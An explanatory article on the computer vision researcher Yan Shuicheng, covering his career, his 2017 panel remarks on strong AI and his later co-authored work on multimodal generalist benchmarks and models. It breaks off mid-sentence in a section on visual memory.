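# Yan Shuicheng on the routes to artificial general intelligence

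## Who is Yan Shuicheng, and from what positions has he spoken about AGI?

Yan Shuicheng (颜水成) is a professor at the National University of Singapore who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises what is in pictures and video. Since 2015 he has also held senior research posts at the technology companies Qihoo 360, Yitu, Sea and Kunlun Tech. Late in his career, after he joined Kunlun in September 2023, his job came to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can.

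Yan trained as a mathematician. His National University of Singapore profile, *YAN Shuicheng*, lists a bachelor's degree (1999) and a doctorate (2004) from Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences, and his current post as Distinguished Professor in the School of Computing. It lists "e-AGI" first among his research interests, where the e stands for "efficient, executive, and evolving", and computer vision second.

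He joined the university in 2007 and founded its Machine Learning and Vision Lab, according to YITU Technology (2019), the company that hired him that year. The IEEE, an engineering society, later made him a fellow for his work on image classification and on subspace learning, a subject close to his training. A photograph of a face consists of many thousands of numbers. Subspace learning is a way to find a much smaller set of combinations of those numbers that is still enough to tell one face from another.

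The online bibliography *Shuicheng Yan* lists at least 901 papers from 2002 to 2025, or about three a month. The number of separate works is smaller, because the list often includes both the preprint and the conference version of a paper. Even so, there are too many for one person to have written alone, and a sentence about AGI in one of them may have come from any of its co-authors. The subjects include recognising faces as people age, brightening dark photographs and trying on clothes virtually. Agents and language models have taken up more of the list in recent years.

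### Network in Network

Yan's best-known early neural network paper, *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013), is about a much narrower topic than AGI. It changed two parts of the convolutional network, then the standard design for image recognition.

A convolutional network begins with small patches of the image. A filter, which is just a list of weights, slides across the picture. At each position $(i,j)$ the network multiplies the patch $x_{i,j}$ by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

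$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

Here $k$ numbers the filters. Each filter produces a "feature map", a grid of scores for where in the image it responded. Lin and colleagues objected that such a filter is linear before the cut at zero, so it can only draw a flat boundary between patches that contain something and patches that don't. Views of a car wheel from the front, the side and half in shadow may not all fall on the same side of that boundary. A network can compensate by using a separate filter for each variant, but the next layer then has to handle all their combinations.

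So they replaced the filter with a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron, which slides over the image as the filter did, with the same weights at every position. Its first layer does the calculation above, with a constant added. Its second layer forms new weighted sums of all the first layer's outputs at that position and again sets the negative sums to zero. In the experiments, the perceptron also had a third layer. These later layers combine the feature maps at a single position without using neighbouring positions, so they are equivalent to convolutions with a filter one pixel wide and one pixel high, which are called 1×1 convolutions.

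The other change came at the end of the network. Older designs unrolled the last feature maps into one long list and passed it through "fully connected" layers, where every input has its own weight to every output. These layers are very large. In VGG-11, a fairly simple image network, one of them holds 25,088 × 4,096 weights, about 103 million, and takes up almost 400 MB of memory, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Lin and colleagues replaced these layers with a final block that produces one feature map per category, and the network averages each map. With ten categories, this gives ten numbers, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. If the "car" map has high scores over much of the picture, its average is high and the answer is "car". The averaging has no weights to learn, so this step cannot overfit (fit the training pictures so closely that it fails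 on new ones).

On CIFAR-10, 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, the network got 10.41% of the test pictures wrong, against 11.68% for the best earlier result without artificially enlarged training data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error was 35.68% against 36.85%. On handwritten digits, the error was 0.47%, just short of the record of 0.45%.

Lin and colleagues also tested the averaging separately. When they put a fully connected layer back in its place, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 11.59%, or to 10.88% with dropout, which randomly silences half of the layer's inputs during training. In an ordinary convolutional network, though, averaging did slightly worse than a fully connected layer with dropout (16.46% against 15.99%). They suspected that linear filters are too weak to produce a usable map for each category. If they are right, the averaging depends on the small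 sliding networks, a view also found in the textbook.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work, including a face detector, had already slid a small network over an image, but with one layer and for one purpose. They made the method general and applied it at every level of the network. When Yitu announced Yan's appointment, it described 1×1 convolution as a standard part of almost all vision models and named GoogLeNet and ResNet, two famous later networks, among those that used it. Yitu was not a neutral judge of its new technology chief's work, but the textbook gives the design its own section, which also suggests that it was important.

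### From recognising pictures to AGI

The 2013 network sorts pictures into categories fixed in advance. Discussing AGI requires more terms, and the example of a robot clearing a dinner table helps distinguish them. In this example, the table has plates, a half-full glass near the edge, and a napkin with one corner under the glass.

A *large language model* is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can list sensible steps for clearing a table, such as emptying the glasses first, then stacking the plates by size, and wiping down last. But it has no view of the actual table and can't move anything on it.

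*Scaling* means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power. A scaled-up language model would probably write a better list that covers more of the awkward cases. One of the main disagreements about AGI is over how much scaling can achieve, and whether it would ever produce a machine that can actually clear the table.

A *multimodal model* handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Given the robot's camera picture and a spoken request to leave the candles, it can identify the candles and detect that the glass still has wine in it. To anticipate what will happen to the glass, the robot also needs a *world model*, which predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A good world model would predict that pulling the napkin brings the glass down, and the robot could then compare pulling the napkin with lifting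 the glass first, before acting.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. For example, a robot agent might pick up a plate, find the dishwasher full, empty it and come back for the rest. An agent may well use a language model to plan, a multimodal model to see and a world model to choose between actions, so these models are often parts of one system rather than alternatives. An agent can also be software without a body, such as a program that books a train ticket by operating a web browser.

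*Brain-inspired AI* is any AI whose design borrows from what is known about the brain's structure or workings, whatever its task. In spiking networks, for example, units exchange brief pulses, as nerve cells do, and stay silent in between, which could save power in a robot that runs on a battery. Yan has also co-authored work on these networks.

Clearing the table perfectly every evening would not make the robot an AGI, because an AGI must handle a broad range of tasks. It could also help with a tax return, learn an unfamiliar board game from its rules and draft a letter to the landlord, without engineers building a new system for each. Definitions differ on how much physical work an AGI must be able to do, and on whether it should be compared with an average person or an expert.

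### Four employers

Yan's first company post was at Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security firm, where he held the titles of vice president and chief scientist. A November 2015 job notice on the forum of VALSE, a Chinese vision seminar, *奇虎360深度学习研究院招聘(颜水城老师团队)* (2015), describes him as head of the firm's new Artificial Intelligence Institute while still an associate professor, with close ties between the institute and his group in Singapore. Qihoo was then expanding from security software into home cameras, dashboard recorders for cars and a smart watch for keeping track of children. The institute's first task was to supply such products with AI, mostly for image recognition.

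Yitu announced Yan as its chief technology officer on 30 July 2019, and he started in August. The company sold computer vision and speech recognition, and that May it had released its own chip, QuestCore, for running AI models in data centres. Biometric Update's *Yitu to develop national open AI platform for computer vision* describes a conference in Seoul that autumn, where Yitu presented the chip, as one of his first major public appearances in the job. In a company release for the event (YITU Technology, 2019), he said that the best-performing AI algorithms now came from industry rather than universities, and that the two needed to work together closely. Many academics would have agreed, and it was also a useful message for Yitu's technology chief to give an audience of academics.

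He was group chief scientist at Sea, a consumer internet company in Singapore, and director of its research lab, Sea AI Lab. The lab's *About Us* lists Sea's three businesses as online games (Garena), shopping (Shopee) and digital payments (SeaMoney). The lab was to develop technology for these and for "new opportunities beyond", a looser brief than he had at Qihoo.

His dates at Sea have to be inferred from mentions of his years on an annual list of highly cited researchers. The lab's page gives those years only up to 2020, so it was probably published before the 2021 list appeared. A Future Forum profile has him in the same post with seven years on the list, the most recent being 2021. SIGGRAPH Asia's conference biography, *Shuicheng Yan*, also has him there but with eight years, so it dates from 2022 at the earliest. That puts him at Sea from about 2021 until 2022 or 2023.

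AGI does not appear in Qihoo's job notice, Yitu's announcement of Yan's appointment or the Sea lab's page, but it was Kunlun Tech's declared strategy. In *天工 AI 搜索*, a stockbroker's report on Kunlun's search product, Feng (2024) writes that Yan joined in September 2023 and lists him as co-chief executive of Tiangong AI, the group's AI business, and head of its 2050 Global Research Institute. Liu, Suhoi and Zhao (2024), who surveyed more than thirty people in Chinese AI for the outlet Jiazi Light Year, give him the same titles in February 2024.

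Kunlun had recently begun working on large language models. Zhao, in *Kunlun Tech to take over AI firm Singularity*, describes it as a developer and distributor of online games that was paying 160 million US dollars for a quarter of Singularity AI, its partner in building a large language model. The model is called Tiangong in Chinese and Skywork in English. TechNode's *Kunlun Tech launches the first LLM-powered search engine in China* (2023) reported that in August 2023, weeks before Yan arrived, Kunlun gave test users access to a search engine built on the model. Kunlun itself claimed that the engine was the first of its kind in China.

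Kunlun Tech was "all in" on AGI and AI-generated content when Yan joined, according to *2023 年第三季度报告* (2023), its report for that quarter. It had received about 6,000 AI chips, with 3,000 more to come, and had announced that it would take control of a chip designer. It offered an app for searching, reading and writing with AI, a game with AI-driven characters, and an assistant in the Opera browser with more than a million users. It made a net loss of about 30 million yuan that quarter, and its research spending for the whole year rose by 40%, to 970 million yuan. Other products were paying for the work on AGI. *2023年年度报告摘要* (2024), the summary of Kunlun's annual report, credits the support for its profits to older businesses, chiefly distributing information to users abroad and running social apps at home.

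An executive in that position has reasons to sound hopeful. Yan told Liu and colleagues that he most looked forward to "super applications" of AI-generated content in 2024, and Kunlun was trying to build such applications. His other main answer was that he had decided a general vision model was impossible without the study of language. That view suited Kunlun, whose flagship was a language model, but it deserves more weight because a vision researcher was admitting that his own field could not build such a model alone.

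The institute's programme was broader than the company's products. Kunlun Tech's *2050 Research* sets out two lines of work: "Foundation Models 2.0" (a foundation model is a large general model on which others build applications) and agents, both virtual and physical. The institute was recruiting in Singapore and offered to employ doctoral students from Yan's university. Yan co-wrote two of the papers shown in *2050 Research*, so his academic work and his company's research overlapped, much as they had at Qihoo.

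It is unclear whether Yan has left Kunlun, or when. The university's profile names Sea among his former employers and gives no current company post. Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛*, reported that Cheng Yu, rather than Yan, presented Kunlun's new models at a technology forum in Beijing in March 2026. Cheng is a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Kunlun's chief scientist. Yan had held different titles at the company, so this doesn't establish that he has left, but it is safer to read his current statements as a professor's than as Kunlun's.

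## What routes to AGI has he described, and what changed after ChatGPT?

Yan's fullest known discussion of AGI comes from a panel at the Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference in Beijing on 21 May 2017, when he worked at Qihoo 360. This was five and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An edited transcript, 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), appeared on an events website three weeks after the panel. He has probably discussed AGI elsewhere too, so a subject's absence from the panel doesn't mean he had no view on it.

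The question in the panel's title was whether to pursue general AI by continuing with deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) driven by big data, or to look for another way. Shan Shiguang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the panel. Yan appeared with four professors, Zha Hongbin and Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Chen Baoquan of Shandong University and Luo Jiebo of the University of Rochester, and with Liang Jia'en, chairman of the AI company Unisound.

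### An unclear goal

The panellists mostly used the terms "strong AI" (强人工智能), roughly meaning general AI, and "weak AI", meaning systems for particular fields. Yan said the concrete goals of strong AI were still not very clear, at least to him. Adapting a popular Chinese saying, he said the ideal is plump but the reality is skinny.

The others on stage meant different things by the term. For Zha, it meant understanding. He said translation systems could already cope with complicated articles, but nobody claimed that they understood them, and a machine that did would be strong AI. Huang had generality in mind, and compared general AI to the computer, which does different jobs when its owner installs different software. A machine might meet Huang's standard but not Zha's, for example by doing every job in an office without understanding any of them. Chen thought strong AI would be a new species,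 and that people should define it before deciding how to build it.

Yan concluded that companies should concentrate on weak AI in fields where it already worked, while universities should pursue strong AI. Companies could join in, he thought, once there were visible successes. He gave no dates and no definition of his own.

This advice suited Qihoo, which needed image recognition for its gadgets. It is also reasonable, because a company can't easily plan products around a goal that nobody can describe. But because the goal is vague, it is hard to tell when the successes have happened.

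Yan regularly discussed how companies and universities should divide the work. His only remark in TMTPost's *An Age Of Ambition*, made at an AI and robotics summit in August 2016, is that AI had brought the two together. At Yitu in 2019, he said that industry had the best-performing algorithms. If so, leaving strong AI to the universities looks less sensible, though he wasn't talking about strong AI at the time.

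### Deep learning as one part of the machine

Yan thought the panel's question was unclear too, so he reworded it to ask whether deep learning can solve every problem purely "end to end", with one network turning the raw input into the final answer and no hand-designed steps in between. He thought not, and gave the example of programs that play Go, which explore a tree of possible moves and use three neural networks to choose the next move and estimate the chance of winning.

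The combination works because the networks reduce the work left to the search, which is ordinary programming. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so a program that followed every line of play for four moves would have to consider roughly $250^4$ positions, or 3.9 billion. If a network picks out the five most promising moves at each step, only $5^4 = 625$ remain. Another network then estimates who is winning in each of those, so the program doesn't have to play every game to the end.

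Yan thought deep learning alone could not solve everything but had become an "indispensable module" (不可或缺的模块) in solving most problems. The example is good evidence that the best Go program of the time was a hybrid, but weaker evidence that it had to be one. Huang was more hopeful about neural networks and said that if the current ones failed at a problem, better ones might solve it with the same data. Liang thought deep learning was probably a poor fit for logic and causal reasoning.

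Yan valued data highly, but mainly for commercial reasons. He said people used to list data, computing power and algorithms as the three ingredients of AI, and by early 2017 had added a fourth, the "scenario" (场景), meaning a practical use. A commercial use has to be both valuable and frequent, and frequent use produces data. He thought curing a rare disease would be valuable but better suited to state funding, because there are so few patients. This explains why companies work where data is plentiful. It does little to show that plentiful data leads to AGI, and may even suggest the opposite, because an AGI would have to handle rare diseases too.

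The panel then argued about rare cases. Chen wanted methods that learn from small amounts of data. Huang replied that big data can solve this problem too, because a system that has seen enough normal events will notice an abnormal one. Yan supported him with an example from antivirus software. Qihoo's older method used an algorithm to separate viruses from harmless files. For a time, the company instead kept a "white list", a huge collection of files it knew to be harmless. Files on a user's computer that matched the list were safe, so Qihoo could concentrate on the rest.

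However, a white list only matches what is already on it, so a harmless program written this morning would look as suspicious as a virus. The list shortens the search for viruses but doesn't recognise any, so it only partly supports Huang. Shan asked why Qihoo hadn't dealt with the ransomware then in the news. Yan answered that it worked on a different principle, attacking through a newly found weakness in a network port, and that Qihoo's engineers had soon released a patch. That was a fair defence of Qihoo, but it also showed that a lot of data about harmless files may not help against a new kind of attack.

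Luo was the most critical of deep learning. He thought it could bring a machine only to the level of a five-year-old, good at perceiving the world but not at reasoning about it. Luo's hair curls when it is long, and he said that his former supervisor's son, a bright three-year-old, failed to recognise him each time he had it cut. He concluded that children under three don't use deep learning. Yan asked whether the boy's model might not have finished learning.

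It was a joke, but people who believe in scaling often make the same argument, that a failure may come from too little training rather than the wrong method. Yan did not go on to discuss making models larger, so he stated no position on scaling in today's sense. He treated data as necessary for commercial AI, but data and deep learning together as not enough to solve everything.

### Learning through several senses

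Shan ended by asking each panellist for a sentence or two. Yan talked about the 2015 film *Chappie*, in which a robot grows up rather like a child. Once the robot has basic movement and control, he said, it learns through sight, hearing and touch, from a teacher and television, until it reaches at least the level of a teenager. He concluded that a good next step for AI was "cross-modal collaborative learning" (跨模态的协同学习).

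He didn't explain the phrase, but a robot might learn this way by knocking a cup off a table, seeing it fall and hearing it break. It would learn something from the sound about what it had just seen, without anyone labelling the video. The next time it saw a cup near the edge, it might expect the crash. Luo had pointed out earlier that a shortage of labelled data held back medical AI, whereas face recognition had advanced quickly because researchers had large numbers of labelled photographs. Yan didn't connect this shortage to learning across senses, but a machine would need fewer labels if it could use one sense to train another.

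Of the five routes people now commonly discuss (scaling, multimodality, world models, agents and brain-inspired AI), this is the one he recommended most directly. Even so, he called it only a good direction for AI's next stage and did not describe it as necessary or sufficient for AGI. Luo agreed at once. Eight years later, both men co-authored *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how far one model can benefit from learning many tasks and kinds of data together.

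The film is also the closest Yan came to describing stages toward AGI: first control of a body, then learning through the senses and from teachers, then a teenager's intelligence. He proposed no test for the last stage, and one would be hard to devise, since a machine might pass a fourteen-year-old's school exams and still be unable to pour a glass of water.

Chappie is an agent of a kind because it acts in the world, but Yan said little about agents in general. When an audience member asked about swarm intelligence, where many simple units together achieve what none could alone, he said his team had done very little on it. He mentioned work at DeepMind and Alibaba on getting units to cooperate in war games. Zha argued that a learning system should find its own data by interacting with its surroundings, but Yan did not take this up.

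He did not mention world models either. His Go example comes close, since the program considers what the board would look like after each move. But the rules of Go determine that exactly, whereas a robot has to learn what its actions will do to a cup. Yan did not connect the two.

### Copying the brain

Huang was the panel's advocate of brain-inspired AI. He said he had realised in 2014 that there was a technical route to strong AI, perhaps one of several, and that pursuing it was the most worthwhile thing he could do with his life. He wanted to copy the structure of biological neural networks very precisely, and expected intelligence, perhaps even consciousness, to emerge from the copy. He was not interested in imitating people's outward behaviour.

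Luo raised the usual objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He added that ResNet, an image network with more than 150 layers, works well, although he was sure that the brain contains nothing like it. Huang replied that a fly has only about a hundred thousand neurons, yet it can take off anywhere, chase and dodge, while an aeroplane needs a runway. He did not object to building aeroplanes, but he wanted someone to build the fly as well. Luo accepted this and said he had only been arguing against mechanical imitation.

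Yan stayed out of the exchange. In his opening remarks he had called Huang's research very suitable for a university, but he didn't say that AGI requires it. He may have thought the route promising or merely worth academic study.

### Art, love and consciousness

Yan was more definite about what AI couldn't do. Shan read out six things that the investor Kai-Fu Lee had listed in a book as beyond big data and deep learning: reasoning across fields, abstraction, knowing why something is so, self-awareness, a sense of beauty, and emotion. Luo thought all six were possible, and that deep learning already handled beauty well. Yan disagreed, saying that a network could produce attractive things only by imitating a style, while Qihoo's designers made beautiful things that had never existed before. He had told the designers this, and they were pleased because it meant AI could not take their jobs.

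Luo replied that painters and composers also study their predecessors before making anything new. A network that had learned what sounds good could try random variations and keep the best. Shan added that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had already found good moves that human players at first couldn't understand. This example is a strong answer to the idea that machines can only imitate, but it is less conclusive about art, because no test comparable to winning a game can prove that a strange painting is good.

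Yan agreed with Lee about emotion. He asked whether you would accept a robot's feeling as real, and return it, if the robot hugged you and said it liked you very much. He called this the hardest point for AI, and noted that 爱, the Chinese word for love, is also spelled "ai" in the Latin alphabet. He said people believe in the affection of a cat or a dog, but would think a machine was only carrying out instructions. Huang retorted that human feelings are only the product of nerve impulses.

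Huang and Yan were partly addressing different questions, since Huang was asking what a machine could be and Yan was asking what people would believe about it. Yan's argument doesn't set a permanent limit, because people's beliefs may change as they get used to such machines. It also has little bearing on AGI if the standard is the ability to do most intellectual tasks, because a machine doesn't need to be loved to do tasks such as accounting.

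A student asked where AI would need to be conscious. Yan thought consciousness would matter in machines that interact with people, who are conscious themselves. Zha and Liang saw no practical need for it. Luo said AI shouldn't have it unless we wanted it to wipe out humanity.

Yan didn't respond to that remark, and he said nothing else that day about controlling or regulating AI. When another student asked about combining AI with Qihoo's computer security work, he replied that since 2015 the company had used deep learning on streams of network data to identify each stream's protocol and application.

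### After ChatGPT

Yan's known statements since November 2022 are much shorter. The most useful is from February 2024, when he told Jiazi Light Year that a general vision model was impossible without the study of language, whereas the learner he imagined in 2017 had sight, hearing and touch, and language was only implied by the teacher and the television.

This is the clearest sign that Yan's view changed. ChatGPT is a likely cause, since it had shown how much a system could learn from text. But the two remarks answered different questions, and a general vision model is far less than an AGI. Yan also told the 2017 panel that he had begun to study speech and the meaning of language when he joined Qihoo, so he may have been moving in this direction for years.

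His interest in multimodality continued. *From Multimodal LLM to Human-level AI* (Fei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists him for a half-hour discussion on 18 June 2024 called "From MM Generalist to Human-level AI" (LLM stands for large language model and MM for multimodal). The discussion closed a tutorial at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. He helped organise the tutorial but gave none of its talks. The group repeated the tutorial in Melbourne that October, and Fei, Li and colleagues (2024) list him for a discussion with the same title. Only the title of the two discussions is known, so neither adds to the record of his opinions.

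The tutorial's abstract, by Fei, Yao and colleagues, goes further than anything Yan is known to have said himself. It describes "an unprecedented trend to achieve human-level AI" through multimodal large language models, which can combine language, images, sound and other sensory data to understand, reason and plan. This is close to his closing thought in 2017, but with a language model at the centre. Yan is credited on the abstract with six other people, so the quoted words may not be his.

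The bigger contrast is in what he thought companies should do. In 2017 he advised them to leave strong AI to universities for the time being. In 2023 he went to lead an institute whose mission, according to Kunlun Tech, was to "accelerate the pace of realization of AGI". Its vision began with "Crossing the 'Singularity'", the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction. This is the company's wording, and mission statements usually leave out doubts.

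Yan may not have changed his mind when he moved to Kunlun. In 2017 he advised companies to wait for visible successes, and ChatGPT could well have counted as one. It could write letters, explain physics and correct computer code, which made it much more general than a face recogniser. But his advice also suited his employer both times, since Qihoo wanted weak AI for its products and Kunlun had declared itself "all in" on AGI. A statement from his years at Sea, between those two jobs, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

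There is some evidence that the interest is his own. His university profile still lists "e-AGI" first, although he has no company post that would explain it. The "e" stands for several words, of which "executive" may refer to agents that carry out tasks and "evolving" to machines that keep learning, as Chappie does. These are qualities he would like an AGI to have, but they don't specify what it would have to be able to do. He made the same complaint about strong AI in 2017.

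The change of term from "strong AI" to "AGI" probably means little, because the whole field made the same change. In 2017 the English term "AGI" was still unfamiliar enough in China that the conference mistranslated it in its programme, and Huang corrected the translation from the stage.

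## What do his papers add about multimodal models, agents and memory?

*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether a machine is learning across the senses, which Yan had recommended in 2017 without saying how to test for it. Yan is the second-last of the paper's 32 authors. Zhang (2024) named him as one of only six collaborators in *Road to L5 MM Generalist*, a talk on an early version of the project, so he was involved early, but it is unclear which of the ideas were his.

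General-Level examines whether a multimodal model that scores higher on more tasks is closer to human-level AI. The project's web page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, answers "NO! But synergy does." Synergy here means improvement on one task or type of data that comes from learning others. For example, learning to draw hands might help a model notice that a hand in a photograph has six fingers.

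The number of tasks a model can attempt is a poor guide to synergy. Zhang illustrated this with a "task dispatcher", a language model that reads a request and forwards it to a suitable specialist program. It could have one program look for a tumour in a scan and another compose a lullaby, but adding a new program would not improve the others.

### Five levels

The paper's rating system, General-Level, has five levels, which Fei and colleagues compare to the levels of self-driving cars. It divides tasks into comprehension (such as answering a question about a chart), generation (drawing a picture from a description) and language alone (translating a letter). Level 1 is for specialists, models built for one task. It has no score of its own, but the best specialist's result on each task becomes the score to beat. Generalists, models that handle many tasks, start at Level 2.

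Zhang's 2024 slides give a formula for each of the other levels. Suppose there are $M$ comprehension tasks and $N$ generation tasks, and the model scores $\sigma_i$ out of 100 on task $i$. The Level 2 score is a plain average:

$$S_2 = \frac{1}{M+N}\sum_{i=1}^{M+N}\sigma_i$$

From Level 3 upwards, a task counts only if the model at least equals the best specialist. Let $\hat\sigma_i$ be $\sigma_i$ when it does and zero when it doesn't. Then:

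$$S_3 = \frac{1}{M+N}\sum_{i=1}^{M+N}\hat\sigma_i$$

Level 4 requires success in both comprehension and generation. If $S_C$ and $S_G$ are the averages of $\hat\sigma$ over those two groups, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_4 = \frac{2\,S_C\,S_G}{S_C+S_G}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers and is zero if either is zero, so brilliant chart reading can't make up for hopeless drawing. Level 5 brings in language, with $S_L$ as the average of $\hat\sigma$ over the language tasks:

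$$S_5 = S_4 \times \frac{S_L}{100}$$

A model's level is in effect the highest one at which it scores above zero. The following example uses invented scores to work through the levels for one model.

| Task (all scores invented) | Best specialist | Model at first | Model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds (comprehension) | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Reading charts (comprehension) | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Drawing pictures (generation) | 35 | 30 | 40 |
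| Adding sound to silent video (generation) | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Translating (language) | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| Summarising (language) | 65 | 60 | 60 |

At first the model averages 50 on the four comprehension and generation tasks but beats no specialist, so it is at Level 2. When its chart reading rises to 60, it beats the chart-reading specialist and reaches Level 3, with $S_3 = 60/4 = 15$. Then its drawing improves to 40, so $S_C = 30$ and $S_G = 20$. This gives $S_4 = 2 \times 30 \times 20 / 50 = 24$ and puts the model at Level 4. When its translation passes the specialist's, $S_L$ becomes 40 and the model reaches Level 5, the top level, with $S_5 = 24 \times 0.4 = 9.6$.

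The first model rose above Level 2 by beating three of the six specialists by five points each. A second model that scored one point below every specialist would stay at Level 2, though many people would find it more useful. The score within a level therefore matters as much as the level.

Fei and colleagues intend scores to fall as the level rises, but in Zhang's version of the formulas they can rise if one group of tasks is much larger than the other. For example, if 99 comprehension tasks average 10 and a single generation task scores 90, $S_3$ is 10.8 and $S_4$ is 18. Averaging each group separately before combining them would prevent this, and the wording of the 2025 talk may mean the team made this change.

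Level 5 also differs from the usual definition of AGI. A machine that had learned each task separately could qualify as an AGI, yet it might rank no higher than Level 2 because specialists did even better. Synergy is more convincing as a route to AGI than as a definition of it. A model that applies what it already knows needs less data for the next task, which would help with the rare diseases that Yan thought in 2017 were unsuitable for companies.

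### How the models scored

To apply the levels, Fei and colleagues built General-Bench, which has 702 tasks and 325,876 test items. It covers 145 skills in 29 subject areas and uses images, video, audio, 3D objects and language. They tested more than a hundred models. Okonkwo reports in *GPT-4V Only Reaches Level-2*, a news article about the project's leaderboard, that the tasks allow free answers instead of multiple choice. The organisers keep the correct answers secret and limit how often a team can submit, which makes it harder to train for the test.

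Level 2 had the most models in the results, which Okonkwo dates to December 2024. Far fewer models reached Level 3, and only a few reached Level 4, among them Mini-Gemini, Emu2-37B and Vitron. None reached Level 5. The article inconsistently puts OpenAI's GPT-4V at both Level 2 and Level 3.

Some models' levels also changed between versions of the project. Zhang's slides placed Claude 3.5 at Level 4 and SEED-LLaMA at Level 3, while Okonkwo places both one level lower. Such changes are unsurprising because a model can rise a whole level by beating one specialist.

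Fei and colleagues found that few generalists beat the best specialists and that most could handle only one kind of data besides language. Most were also better at comprehension than at generation. Zhang's talk suggests a reason. Comprehension discards information, since thousands of different photographs should all lead to the answer "dog", but a model that draws a dog needs the details. The two goals may therefore conflict when one network is trained for both. In *Beyond Evaluation*, Fei (2025) still listed whether generation harms comprehension as an open question.

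Synergy was strongest between images and video. Language helped with the other kinds of data, but none of them significantly helped with language. This fits Yan's remark in 2024 that a general vision model was impossible without the study of language. It is less encouraging for his 2017 idea of a robot whose senses teach one another, although images and video did seem to help each other.

Fei and colleagues concluded that models often struggle to transfer knowledge between types of task or data, and that this leaves them short of AGI. The models they tested are now at least about two years old, so the fact that none reached Level 5 is weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

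### Does beating a specialist show synergy?

These conclusions assume that a generalist model's win over the best specialist is evidence of synergy. A direct test would be to train one model on task A, another on task B and a third on both, then check whether the third does better on each. General-Level rejects this test as impractical because a finished generalist has probably learned both tasks together already, and retraining it without one of them would be too expensive.

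But a generalist could also beat a specialist because it is larger or has seen more examples of the same task. Fei and colleagues say that specialists are often smaller than generalists and mostly lack a language model at their core. A huge network trained only on birds might well beat a small one trained only on birds, but because of scale rather than synergy.

It is unclear from the models named at Level 3 whether a model must be large to reach it. Okonkwo's examples are large, with 26 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), judging by their names. Zhang's examples include one with 7 billion, so a model doesn't have to be very large, but that one may have needed to beat only one specialist.

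The comparison can also hide synergy, because the specialists have usually trained on the task's own training set and the generalists have not. Fei and colleagues call the comparison "unfair" for this reason, but necessary. A generalist may have learned a lot about birds from drawing them and still lose to a network trained on photographs almost the same as those in the test.

Their defence is mainly about cost, which is a good reason not to retrain a hundred large models but doesn't separate synergy from the effects of size or data. A cheaper check would be to train two small networks of the same size on the same bird photographs, and also train one of them to draw. If that network recognised birds better than the other, the drawing would be the likely cause. Enough such experiments would show how often real synergy is present when a model beats a specialist.

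Zhang's formula also fails to exclude the dispatcher, as he wanted it to, because a dispatcher that always called the best specialist would equal it on every task and lose no points. The 2025 talk refers to *exceeding* the specialist, so ties no longer count. However, a dispatcher could still exceed the benchmark's specialist by calling a newer one.

### Vitron

This weakness matters for Vitron, one of the few models at Level 4, because it uses specialists. Fei, Wu and colleagues (2024) built Vitron to understand, generate, segment and edit images and video. Segmenting means marking exactly which pixels belong to an object. Yan is the last of the paper's five authors. All five later worked on General-Level, so they were partly grading their own model. Their slides give Yan's affiliation as Skywork AI, part of Kunlun. A headline on the investor site Moomoo calls him the leader, but that may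 refer to Kunlun's research institute rather than this project.

Vitron has three parts. Encoders first convert images, videos and selected regions of a picture into a form that a language model can use. The language model is Vicuna-7B, according to *Vitron*, a technical blog post by Baobao Algorithm Notes. Specialist models then do visual work such as generating or tracking.

The language model calls the right specialist module by writing a structured text response. For example, if someone asks Vitron to follow the white dog through a video of a busy park, the language model has to identify the right animal and write a call to the tracking module, which marks the dog in each frame. Fei, Wu and colleagues trained the system in three phases to improve its understanding of pictures and its ability to carry out tasks.

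In a June 2025 survey of multimodal models, Fei and colleagues listed Vitron as the only one that could both perceive and generate images and video at the pixel level. On General-Bench, it was one of the few models about as good at generation as at comprehension.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from synergy. Fei cites Vitron as an example of "synergistic training", so the team evidently thinks training on one task improves performance on others. But a good score for generation could come largely from the specialist models, with the language model mostly passing requests to them. The team could test this by comparing Vitron with a version that has the same specialists but a language model trained only to call them.

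Yan also co-authored a model with the opposite design, *OMG-LLaVA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues). It is meant to combine precise segmentation with the ability to reason and follow written instructions. It has one image encoder, one decoder and one language model, all trained together, rather than a set of connected specialist models. OMG-LLaVA matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks. These results are better evidence for a single shared network than Vitron's, though OMG-LLaVA handles far fewer kinds of task. Yan co-authored both papers, so neither design can be taken as his settled view of how to build a generalist.

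### Visual memory

When a multimodal model writes a long answer about a picture, it tends to rely more and more on the text it has already written and less on the picture. If asked to count the red cars in a crowded car park, it might miscount early on and then reason correctly from the wrong number. In *VisMem*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by giving the model a visual memory to consult as it writes. Yan is the last of the ten authors.

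They added special markers to the model's vocabulary, which it can produce between ordinary words to trigger either short-term or long-term memory. A small network called the query builder then condenses the model's internal representations of the picture and its recent text into eight vectors (lists of numbers). Another small component uses these to produce the memory. Short-term memory consists of eight vectors with details of the picture, and long-term memory consists of sixteen with more general knowledge. The system inserts the memory vectors after the marker, and the model uses them as it continues writing.

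One example in the paper is a request to find the promotional packet of a particular brand of crisps on a shelf. Short-term memory should help the model pick out the right packet, and long-term memory should help it recognise a promotion label.

Yu and colleagues trained the system by trial and error in two stages. In the first, they left the main model unchanged and trained the memory components to increase

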